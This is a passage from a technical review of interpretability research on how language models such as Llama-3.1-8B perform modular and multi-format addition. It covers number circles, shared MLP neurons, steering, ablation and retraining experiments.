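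The model may have learned pairs such as 14 and February separately. This would fit the drop in accuracy for sums above 24, since people rarely have to name the month that comes twenty months after October. Or the notation might be the problem, if "mod 12" appears too rarely in the training text for the model to connect it with an ability it has. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, so we can't choose between these explanations.

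Converting a sum to a month requires knowing roughly how large the sum is. The result subspace for months overlaps strongly only with the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and on these circles 4, 14, 24 and 34 all share a position, even though they stand for April, February, December and October. The model must get the size of the sum from somewhere else, perhaps from a weaker signal on the longer circles.

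The addition is therefore the shared part of the calendar task, and the step from 14 to February may be specific to months. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before July, or questions that ask how many months lie between July and September, so we don't know how the model handles them. Both would be useful tests, because rotation works equally well in either direction, but an adder would have to handle a negative offset, or the model would need to subtract.

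### The missing month circle

To compute the sum by rotating around a circle of months, the model would need that circle at the last position by layer 18. Engels and colleagues intervened on a circle at the month's own token, in earlier layers. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a month circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The sum was available several layers before that, so this later circle can't have produced it.

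A circle may exist even when an analysis fails to find one. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues at first saw no circle for the answer at the last position either. They then used regression to subtract everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the offset alone. The remainder at layer 25 formed a very clear circle, with the answers in weekday order. A similar circle could be hidden in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 18.

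Engels and colleagues thought the late circle might come from an algorithm like the Clock, with the model rotating from one weekday to another in its late MLPs. It could equally be a by-product of choosing an output. If the model always represents weekdays on a circle, a circle will appear once it has converted its sum to a weekday, however it computed the sum. The late circle fits both accounts, so the 14 that came out of the month questions is much more informative. On a month circle, 14 and 2 are the same point, so an activation that held only that circle could not have determined which of the two the model output on the addition prompt.

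The model still seems to read the starting month from the earlier circle. Between the month's token and the addition in layer 18, it has to convert August from a point at 240° on a twelve-month circle to an 8 on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

### Steering with probes from plain sums

Swapping moves everything in a subspace, so it doesn't show how the subspace encodes the number. To test the encoding, Feucht and colleagues steered the model on all four tasks with Fourier probes trained only on plain sums of numbers up to 199. For example, they moved the activation after layer 18 to the position for 6 on several circles at once, then checked whether the model answered a month question with "June". They used circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months, and only 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays.

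Steering every question towards each month, weekday or hour in turn worked well on average, but the average hides large differences between questions. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most target months, while steering "three months after January" largely failed. Nobody has explained why two such similar questions differ so much.

The steering also worked only when the circles were enlarged tenfold. Goodfire says in a footnote to its post on the work that this leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". If the later layers simply read the sum from these circles, a change of normal size should be enough.

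*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) repeated the steering on Llama-3.1-8B with newly trained probes and found the same six periods at layer 18. With the tenfold enlargement, the model gave the intended number in 60% of cases for plain addition (4% by chance), the intended weekday in 55% (14% by chance) and the intended month in 65% (8% by chance). In a separate test of different strengths, reducing the factor from ten to five raised the rate for months from 66% to 79% and for weekdays from 45% to 65%, while a factor of twenty brought both close to chance. The original experiments may therefore have understated how reliable steering is, but five times the natural size is still far outside what the model normally produces.

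The experiment by Feucht and colleagues also tests less of the month task than the swaps do, because they steered month questions only to numbers from 1 to 12, which need no wrapping. Getting "June" from a 6 shows that the model can answer a month question by reading a number from the directions used for plain sums. For evidence that it can also turn a 14 into February, we have to rely on the swaps.

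It is less clear whether the model needs these directions. Yudin removed all twelve probe directions at layer 18 (a sine and a cosine for each period), and accuracy fell only slightly, from 69% to 67% for weekdays, from 66% to 62% for months and from 92% to 86% for addition. New probes could still read the sum from what was left, and they failed only after Yudin removed about 36 dimensions. This suggests that the model keeps several copies of the sum and that the original probes found only one.

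In another experiment, Yudin trained new probes at each layer and removed their directions from one layer at a time. Removing them at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%, while accuracy on country capitals didn't change. The result for layer 18 is hard to reconcile with the drop of two points in the first experiment, because both removed twelve directions for the same six periods. Yudin doesn't resolve this. If the smaller drop is right, the model can answer without these directions, even though steering shows that they can change the answer.

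The result of the second experiment could come from a single sum that layer 18 writes to the residual stream and several later layers use. Layers 19 and 20 read that same stream, so removing the sum anywhere along the way would do damage. The result therefore doesn't establish Yudin's conclusion that each layer from 18 to 22 holds its own copy.

### Other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and say they can't assume other models work the same way. Yudin used the same model, apart from a preliminary look at Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In Qwen, the probes worked well only for periods 2 and 100. With only those two circles, a model would have trouble telling 14 from 16. Qwen may have part of the same mechanism, or it may add in another way.

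Haim and McNamee compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a twelve-hour clock. They computed the average difference between the activations for, for example, January and February, and added it at the month's token to see whether the answer changed accordingly. They did the same for the offset. At the last token, they added the average difference between questions the model answers with one month and questions it answers with another.

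Changes to the month or the offset worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes to the last token worked in the final third. Within each model, the switch came at the same depth for all three tasks, to within 2.5% of the model's layers. A single shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would three separate mechanisms that happen to sit at the same depth. Haim and McNamee did not test whether the tasks share any parts.

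Their method is also not suited to finding an intermediate sum, because it groups questions by the month in the answer. The average for June therefore mixes questions with a sum of 6 and questions with a sum of 18. If a model represented these sums as different numbers at layer 18, the average there would be blurred, and it would become clear only after the model had converted both to June. This may partly explain why changes to the last token took over so late.

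Mistral 7B's mistakes give some reason to doubt that it shares Llama's trouble with questions that go past December. In the answers that Engels and colleagues list, Mistral got 60 of the 66 questions that stay within the year right (91%), and 65 of the 78 that go past it (83%). Of its 19 wrong answers, 17 were one month too early, whether or not the question went past December. An adder that is often off by one would produce these mistakes, and so would a rotation that stops slightly short. Swapping "6 + 8 =" into one of Mistral's month questions, and the month question into a sum, would be a much better way to find out which it uses.

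## The neurons behind the shared addition, and what retraining reveals

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that produce the sum in month problems and in plain addition. They wanted to check whether the model uses the same neurons for both tasks, or separate ones that write in the same directions.

### Finding neurons by where they write

A neuron adds a fixed vector, d, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of this vector lies in the subspace that DAS had found for a task's result. If R is the matrix that DAS learned for the subspace, the neuron's write score is

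ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the subspace, and 0 means it writes nothing there. A random vector would score about 0.06 for the 16-dimensional subspace of plain addition. The researchers kept every neuron that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Only 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. A neuron just above the threshold still writes mostly outside the subspace, so it may affect things besides the sum.

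The same threshold picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of them are among the 28 addition neurons, except one of the hours neurons. The Jaccard overlap between months and addition is only 16/28, or 0.57, because 12 of the addition neurons did not pass the threshold for months.

We should expect some of this overlap because the four tasks' result subspaces overlap, and a neuron that writes to one will often write to the others. The write score also doesn't measure whether a neuron is active when the model answers a question about months.

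The activations are better evidence. When Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all questions with the same sum, the average rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the pattern was similar in all four tasks. Neuron 8409, for example, has a period of 10. One of the two readings that make up its activation is negative when the model has to find the time seven hours after 06:00 or the month seven months after June. It is also negative for the time seventeen hours after 16:00, where the numbers being added have the same last digits, 7 and 6. The neuron therefore responds to the same numbers whether they stand for hours or months, as shared computation requires.

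Each group of neurons also writes to the circle that matches its period, and different groups write at right angles to each other. The neurons that passed for addition but not for months or weekdays all have longer periods, and those with period 100 passed only for addition. This makes sense because the sum in a month question never exceeds 36.

### Multiplying two readings

Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs takes two readings of the residual stream h, one with a gate vector g and one with an up vector u. Its activation is

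SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

When the model answers a cyclic question, many of the 28 neurons use their gate reading for one input and their up reading for the other. In neuron 8887, which has period 5, the gate reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up reading responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. "Six hours after 15:00" activates both. Feucht and colleagues call such neurons split and count 17 of them on the hours questions. They classify a neuron as split if each of its two vectors overlaps at least 50% more with one input's subspace than with the other's. Both vectors could favour the same input and still meet this criterion, so the true number could be lower.

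Multiplying the readings matters because adding angles requires products, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, where x would be the angle of the starting hour and y the angle of the offset. One neuron could multiply the cosines and another the sines. If they wrote their outputs in opposite directions, the second product would be subtracted from the first, giving the cosine of the sum. Real neurons can do this only roughly, because SiLU maps negative gate readings to values near zero.

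The split neurons multiply readings of the two inputs, which Kantamneni and Tegmark never observed. However, Feucht and colleagues did not establish that these neurons follow the identity. Neuron 8887 also fits the heuristics account, since it can be described as a rule that applies when the start is a multiple of five and the offset is one more than a multiple of five.

In plain addition ("a + b ="), none of the 28 neurons is split. Both of each neuron's readings respond to both numbers, perhaps because the model has already begun to combine the numbers before the MLP. The evidence that these neurons perform the same operation is therefore stronger across the three cyclic tasks than between those tasks and plain addition.

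### How the neurons compute 18 + 4

For the question "what time will it be four hours after 18:00?", the model needs the sum 22. On the circle with period 5, 18 is equivalent to 3, and 4 stays 4. Their sum is 7, which is equivalent to 2, so the answer belongs at 144°.

Six neurons work on this circle. Each one's output vector forms an arrow in the circle's plane, and its activation stretches, shrinks or reverses that arrow. The model adds the six arrows, and the total points to about 144°, so no single neuron has to encode the answer. When Feucht and colleagues kept the offset fixed and varied the starting hour, the total turned with the sum, though it only roughly matched the ideal angles. This fits the Clock account better than a collection of independent rules, because the neurons produce the correct angle only in combination.

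The other groups do the same on their own circles, where 22 lies at 0° for period 2, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive on this question. The four active circles all repeat after 20 steps, so they fit 2, 22 and 42 equally well. Those sums would give different answers (02:00, 22:00 and 18:00), so the size of the sum must come from elsewhere, as with months.

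Two neurons form the period-2 group. Neuron 10297 responds when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Their output vectors point in nearly the same direction within the sum's subspace (cosine similarity 0.997), but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push the residual stream in opposite directions. By this description, neither neuron responds to two odd numbers, so only the absence of the signal for an odd sum would mark their sum as even.

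When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero at the last token, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This supports the idea that small circles separate numbers that are too close together on the large ones.

### Removing the neurons

Feucht and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the 28 neurons by setting their activations to zero and, in a separate test, zeroing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP. They also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activations. The table gives the accuracy in each case, with offsets of up to one cycle for the cyclic tasks. The accuracies without any intervention differ slightly from the earlier ones.

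| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 active in the layer's MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

All four tasks depend heavily on the same 28 neurons, so this layer is unlikely to contain separate adders. Removing the layer's other MLP neurons lowers accuracy only slightly, so they contribute little to the tasks. When the months task included offsets of up to twenty-four months, removing them even raised accuracy from 65% to 71%. The attention heads and every other layer were still working, so these results don't show that 28 neurons are enough to add.

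These neurons are not strictly necessary either. Without them, the model still answers half of the hours questions and more than a third of the months questions correctly, far above chance. Other neurons may supply part of the sum, or the model may have memorised some of the answers.

Reversing the signs does more damage because it supplies a wrong number instead of just removing the right one. It rotates each group's contribution by 180°, which swaps odd and even on the period-2 circle and turns a 4 into a 9 on the period-10 circle.

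Feucht and colleagues suspect that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the new errors in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers. The long-period neurons could supply some of the missing information about size.

The neurons also matter for questions with other wordings. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", from 86% to 48% on a version in which the speaker learned 24-hour time in the military, and from 51% to 34% on a question about the month of a birthday.

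Some of the other wordings are less useful as evidence because the model answers them poorly anyway. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it got 19% right, and 13% without the 28 neurons. On a question about the time of a flight, removing the neurons reduced accuracy from 39% to 23%, but keeping only those neurons reduced it to 20%. The rest of the layer therefore seems to matter at least as much for that wording.

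### Missing controls

Goodfire calls these neurons a general-purpose addition module, but Feucht and colleagues reported the effects of removing them only on the four tasks, not on unrelated abilities such as recalling facts or completing ordinary sentences. If removing the neurons hurt those abilities just as much, the neurons might be doing something more general than addition. Yudin's control on country capitals doesn't rule this out, because it removed directions from the residual stream, not these neurons.

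The ablations also lack a comparison with random neurons. This is a smaller problem, because ablating 28 random neurons out of about 14,000 would probably make little difference. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) made that comparison in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using much larger sets of neurons in Llama-3-8B. When they replaced arithmetic neurons with their average activations from layer 16 onwards, the score of the correct answer fell rapidly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

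Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the more important control in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They searched Llama and Qwen models for attention heads that matter for mathematics, code and other abilities, and set the chosen heads to zero. Removing as few as five heads reduced performance on the targeted ability by up to 60% but left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. They also found heads whose removal damaged many abilities. Researchers who tested only mathematics could mistake those for mathematics heads, and could make the same mistake with neurons.

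### Training the circles directly

If Llama-3.1-8B adds months by reading numbers from circles, making those circles more accurate should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this prediction in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Several of them had also worked on the original study.

Todd and colleagues used month questions with sums of up to 96, such as "What month is eighty months after April?", and counted an answer as correct if the right month scored highest among the twelve. The original model got 36.3% of the 1,074 questions right. They then trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For ordinary fine-tuning, they trained an adapter in layer 3 so that the model would give the right month.

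For what they call geometric supervision, they trained an adapter in layer 4 to change the arrangement of the activations at the last token in layer 18, without using the right answers. They used probes trained on plain sums to find circles for the starting month and the offset, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. They rotated or reflected ideal circles to match the model's own, and enlarged them to 1.45 times the original size. For each value, such as an offset of 17, they then trained the adapter to move the average activation towards its ideal position on each circle. A second part of the objective controlled how widely individual activations spread around their average. They trained both adapters only on questions with sums of up to 24.

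| Model | All sums | Sums of 2–24 | Sums of 25–48 | Sums of 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Geometric supervision | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

The totals are for each method's best settings, which Todd and colleagues chose using the full set of questions. When they chose the settings using only sums of 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. So geometric supervision is about as good as ordinary fine-tuning here, despite the small difference in the table.

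With the adapter, the model correctly answered two thirds of the questions with sums above 48, even though the adapter never learned which month corresponds to a sum and the layers after it did not change. Those later layers can therefore probably turn a number like 75 into March much more often than the original answers suggested. This makes it less likely that the model has only learned separate pairs, such as 14 and February.

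Other results are harder to reconcile with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the model often computes the correct sum even when it gives the wrong answer. If the error occurs when the model converts the sum to a month, changing the layers after the addition should help correct it. But when Todd and colleagues trained adapters on the right answers, adapters placed after about layer 14 hardly helped, while those placed earlier did help.

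Retraining all the weights in layers 16 to 31 corrected every mistake for sums of up to 24, but left accuracy for sums above 48 at 28%. Both sets of findings would make sense if the sum is often correct but too weakly represented for the later layers to convert reliably. An addition prompt might still recover the sum after a swap, since it doesn't need the conversion.

### Which part of the training mattered

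Todd and colleagues varied the target to see what produced the gain. Training on random planes instead of the number circles gave 28.4% accuracy, lower than the original model's. Keeping the right planes but shuffling the values' positions gave 10.2%. The planes and the order of the numbers therefore both matter, which supports the base-10 circle account.

Other results suggest that much of the gain comes from making the inputs more distinct, with a further gain from the circular shape. Training only the period-2 circles, which record whether the month and the offset are odd or even, gave 63.0%. Knowing only this isn't enough to answer the questions, so the training must have improved more than the circles it targeted. Arranging the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, and enlarging the model's own uneven arrangement gave 61.9%.

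The training targeted only the circles for the month and the offset, but it also made the circles for the sum clearer, as we would expect if the model adds the two inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect circle, the fit improved by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods. Ordinary fine-tuning, which didn't target circles at all, had a similar effect.

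Todd and colleagues did not examine the 28 neurons. Neither adapter changed those neurons' weights, so the retrained models may be giving the same neurons better inputs. Setting the neurons to zero in the retrained models would test this. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should disappear.

### Why copying the circles failed

Todd and colleagues tested whether the improved circles were sufficient to raise the original model's accuracy. For each question, they copied the retrained model's positions on the targeted circles into the original model at layer 18. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied random directions.

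The timing of the copy may explain this. The circles hold the month and the offset, but the researchers appear to have replaced them after layer 18's MLP had added the two numbers. If so, the clearer input came too late to affect the addition. Copying the circles into the stream just before that MLP would better test whether they are sufficient.

Todd and colleagues also looked for the directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Copying activations along the top 16 directions into the original model raised its accuracy to 68.9% when they came from a model trained with geometric supervision, and to 65.5% when they came from one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Using 16 random directions instead left accuracy at 36.5%.

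To find out what these directions carry, the researchers replaced their contents with averages. For geometric supervision, using the average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, while the average for the same offset gave 22.2% and for the same starting month 20.7%. The directions therefore mainly carry the sum. Someone relying on statistics alone would have picked the offset, because it accounted for 64% of the variation in the difference between the models and the sum for only 44%.

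A clearer sum is nearly enough to produce the improvement, but much of it lies outside the circles that the training targeted. Some of it may lie on the sum's own circles, which these copies did not test separately, and some may be structure that nobody has described yet. Copying only one direction raised accuracy to 49.2%, or 54.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. One direction can't hold a full position on a circle, but it could hold the sum's approximate size, which the short circles lack, though this is only a guess.

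None of these copies shows whether the retrained model needs the circles. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the circles from that model and see whether the mistakes return.

### A second test, and effects on other tasks

Todd and colleagues also applied geometric supervision to line breaks. They wrapped web text to a fixed width, so the model had to infer the width from earlier lines and break the next one at the right place. Llama-3.1-8B represents the number of characters since the last break on a helix in layer 5. Training an adapter to bring this helix closer to an ideal one reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. Training a single probe direction to give the count reduced the error to 7.9, so the shape of the helix added little.

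As with months, copying the improved helix into the original model barely helped, and the error was still 12.9 characters. Removing the helix directions the probes had found also had little effect on the original model at widths up to 150. Removing a different set of three directions, along which the average activations varied most, raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

But training an ideal helix in those more important directions hardly worked, leaving an error of 13.2. The best directions for training the model are evidently not always the ones it relies on most, so the gain from training the number circles is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model normally computes with them.

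If several tasks share an adder, an adapter that improves performance on months might improve the other tasks too. Todd and colleagues tested the months adapters only on predicting ordinary text, on a general multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The months adapter trained with geometric supervision changed the MMLU score from 65.4% to 65.5% and the GSM8K score from 52.5% to 52.0%. Geometric supervision on line breaks lowered the scores to 62.5% and 49.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks left them almost unchanged.

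These benchmarks show little sign that the months training damaged other abilities, but they are a poor test of reuse. The mathematics problems let the model write out its steps, and many of its mistakes may be unrelated to addition. Todd and colleagues did not report accuracy on plain sums, weekdays or hours. Weekday and hour questions that go past one cycle would be especially useful, because the original model gets more than a third of them wrong. If the months adapter raised accuracy on these questions without any training on weekdays or hours, that would be good evidence that it had improved something the tasks share. If accuracy stayed the same, the tasks could still share an adder, since an adapter in layer 4 might only have changed how the model reads month questions.

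## The same sum in digits, words, other languages and code

The same addition can be written as "44 + 22 =", as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", or as a story about someone with 44 cookies who gets 22 more. If a model solves all three versions with one mechanism, its arithmetic is format-invariant.

Format invariance is a weaker claim than reuse across tasks, because the numbers, the operation and the answer stay the same and only the way the sum is written changes. To find the month six months after August, a model also has to convert August to 8 and 14 to February. But reuse across tasks does not guarantee format invariance. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for digits and months, but it could use different ones for sums in Italian.

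Models can get calculations wrong in an unfamiliar script even when they can read its numbers. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 calculations in twenty other scripts, such as Bengali and Thai, and gave them to four large models. Accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average. The models could still convert numbers in most of these scripts into ordinary digits, and Llama 3.3 converted all thirty of its Bengali numbers correctly. Listing which digit corresponds to which helped more than any other change to the prompt. These results don't show whether the unfamiliar digits failed to reach the usual addition mechanism or went through a worse one.

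In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found early evidence of sharing between digits and ordinary number words in GPT-J. They ranked the 4,096 entries of the vector that the MLP in layer 19 adds to the residual stream by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 entries for calculations in digits were also in the top 400 for calculations in words. Each list shared only 22% or 23% of its entries with the list for questions that ask the model to repeat a number from the prompt, so having a number as the answer can't explain most of the overlap. The overlap with the list for factual questions was about 10%, which is chance level. But every neuron in the layer can contribute to any of these entries, so this is better evidence for a shared representation than for shared neurons.

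Other evidence for a shared representation is weaker than it looks. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a single linear probe on Mistral 7B read the size of numbers almost perfectly in both decimal and scientific notation. But the probe was trained on both notations, so it could have added together two separate directions, one for each. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that sums in digits and in English words produce similar activations in the middle of a model. But the paper notes that the vectors for "8" and "eight" are already similar when they enter the model, so some resemblance would appear without any arithmetic.

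### Digits and number words in thirteen models

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one worked example in the same format.

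To find the neurons behind an answer, they paired each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last token contributed to the difference between the model's two answers. They used the model's actual answers, right or wrong, because using the correct ones would have meant looking for neurons that could produce 66 even in a model that never outputs it. For each format, they took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit.

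| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The digit and English circuits thus share about a quarter of their neurons, and the digit and Italian circuits about an eighth. Both overlaps are far above chance, but most of the top neurons differ. Some neurons would be specific to one format even if the model had a single adder, because neurons at the last token also help to choose the first token of the answer, which may differ between "66" and "sixty-six". Sun found that in Gemma 2 2B, even digit sums of different lengths rely on somewhat different connections. Measuring the overlap between two separate sets of digit sums would help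 show how much overlap to expect when the format stays the same.

A neuron shared across formats also may not help compute the sum. The paired prompts differ only in the operation, so a neuron that just detects that the operation is addition could score highly in every format.

The correlations across models cover only 13 models of very different sizes, and a larger model may have both more overlap and better Spanish for unrelated reasons. Comparing problems within one model avoids this. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit and called the total the problem's loading. Problems that the model solved had significantly higher loadings than those it failed in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations between loading and success were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

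The model almost always gets a problem wrong when the problem hardly engages the digit circuit, and is more likely to be right, though it still often fails, when the circuit is strongly engaged. This pattern makes sense if the circuit adds whatever numbers reach it. A model that misreads the Italian "settantaquattro" (74) as 64 could add correctly and still give a wrong answer. It could also make a mistake when writing the answer out.

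De Varda and colleagues checked that the pattern did not come from the approximation in attribution patching. They ran a model on the version of a problem with plus and minus exchanged, but set the digit circuit's neurons to their activations from the original version. The more this restored the model's preference for the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

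Arithmetic circuits don't seem to be specific to digits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers put together problem sets on which the model was 80% accurate in every format. The circuit from any format predicted which problems the model would solve in any other, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. A circuit built only from digit problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing, though this may be partly because it was built from 400 problems, while the circuit from correct answers was built from 1,600.

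De Varda and colleagues see this as a sign that all four formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. Alternatively, some problems, such as those with only two short numbers, may be easier in every format and also produce higher loadings. Loading is also not always the best predictor of success. In English, it explained 11.0% of the variation in success, while the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that this method can establish that two formats engage the same neurons, but not that those neurons compute the same thing in both.

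### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues examined what the neurons do in more detail, using symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. These formats are easier in one respect, because the numbers were written as numerals in all three. The answer was always a single numeral. They studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and looked for neurons using only problems that the model solved.

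For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons at the last token from layer 16 upwards by attribution patching, then re-ranked the best candidates by real patching. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats. Three random lists of 200 neurons per layer would be expected to share fewer than one neuron across these sixteen layers. The overlap was highest with lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell with longer lists. The researchers conclude that a small set of neurons serves every format, while less important neurons tend to be specific to one.

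Naganna and colleagues then replaced the neurons in this shared core with their average values to test whether the model needs them, and did the same to all the other neurons in these layers to test whether the core is enough. They report that the core is both necessary and sufficient. That claim covers only the late MLPs, because the attention heads and all layers below 16 kept working normally.

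The scale also makes sufficiency easier to reach. The score of 0 was set by a model with averages in place of every attention head and MLP neuron, so a model with intact attention and early layers might score above 0 without any of the shared neurons. The score also depends on the ratio of the correct answer's logit to the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.9 even though the model answers incorrectly.

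Naganna and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons do the same job in each format by sorting them into the families of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had described, such as responding to a range of results or to the remainder of an operand. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the neurons they could classify belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when they shuffled the labels. For subtraction, only 23.5% did, compared with less than 1% after shuffling.

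This is some evidence of shared computation, but the families are broad. A neuron that favoured even results when the sum was in symbols and multiples of five when it was in code would count as a match. Most of the shared addition neurons also respond to the result, which is the same in every format, so they could match because they represent the same answer, even if the model computed it differently.

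### What the transplant carries

Naganna and colleagues examined problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. For example, Llama-3-8B might add 25 and 38 correctly in Python but get "25 + 38 =" wrong. In such a case, they copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the Python run into the symbolic one. Copying activations from code or word problems into symbolic sums corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activation states of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

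However, the transplant may just copy in the answer. It covers neurons in every layer from 16 to the last, and a linear probe can read the answer from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. Copying these activations from a run that ends in 63 would write 63 into the residual stream, even if symbolic sums had a separate, faulty adder. The argument against separate circuits therefore depends mostly on the overlap between the neurons.

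Naganna and colleagues included a control that could help, in which the transplanted activations come from a different sum. Suppose they come from 30 + 17 in Python and go into "25 + 38 =". The model should answer 63 if the transplant only switches on the adder for symbolic sums, but 47 if it transfers the result. The paper describes this control but does not discuss its outcome in the text. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the model answered 47 as well as how often it answered correctly.

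If the model answered 47, the transplant could have carried either the finished sum or the two numbers to be added. Swapping only one operand would distinguish these possibilities, but the swap would have to happen before the model adds the numbers. It would therefore need to target the residual stream around layers 16 and 17 rather than neurons throughout the second half of the model.

### A route that works only for direct sums

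A result that seems to contradict format invariance comes from Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*. They looked for the least communication between tokens that Llama-3-8B needs for arithmetic, and developed the following restrictions on sums of three numbers:

1. Up to layer 14, no token has information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers replace its activation with an average over prompts that have the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere.
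2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can read from all the others, but they can't read from one another.
3. From layer 17 onwards, the last token works alone.

Every token could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking this ruined the model's performance. With these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums it normally solves. Five of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and some of them attended mainly to one particular operand.

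Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same restrictions to other wordings. The table gives the share of normally correct answers that survived.

| Wording | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is", or "the difference" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get", or "subtract" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| A story about John and Jane's cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
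| Python code that prints the result | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The unrestricted model solved over 99% of the stories and programs, so difficulty doesn't explain the collapse. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these formats require extra components for understanding language or code.

The missing part may be more specific than that. The averages come from prompts with the same wording and different numbers, so they should still record that John and Jane are pooling their cookies. But they erase information about a number everywhere except at its own token. In the unrestricted model, information about the 6 might move to the word "cookies" after it, and from there to the last token. In the program, the value assigned to "a" on an earlier line may have to move to the "a" in "a + b". The restrictions block both routes.

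The researchers used the settings they had found for three-number sums and did not report looking for settings that worked better on stories or code. A shorter waiting period or more layers for transferring information might have been enough.

### The operation arrives before the numbers

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced in more detail how Llama-3-8B processes word problems. They built 3,600 one- or two-step problems in closely matched pairs, with numbers up to 50. In one pair, someone with some stuffed animals receives more in one problem and gives some away in the other.

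Cheng and colleagues patched the last token's activations between such problems and found that information about the operation arrives at around layers 13 and 14. Information about the numbers arrives at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs begin to compute the answer at layer 18. They call this sequence "abstract-then-compute".

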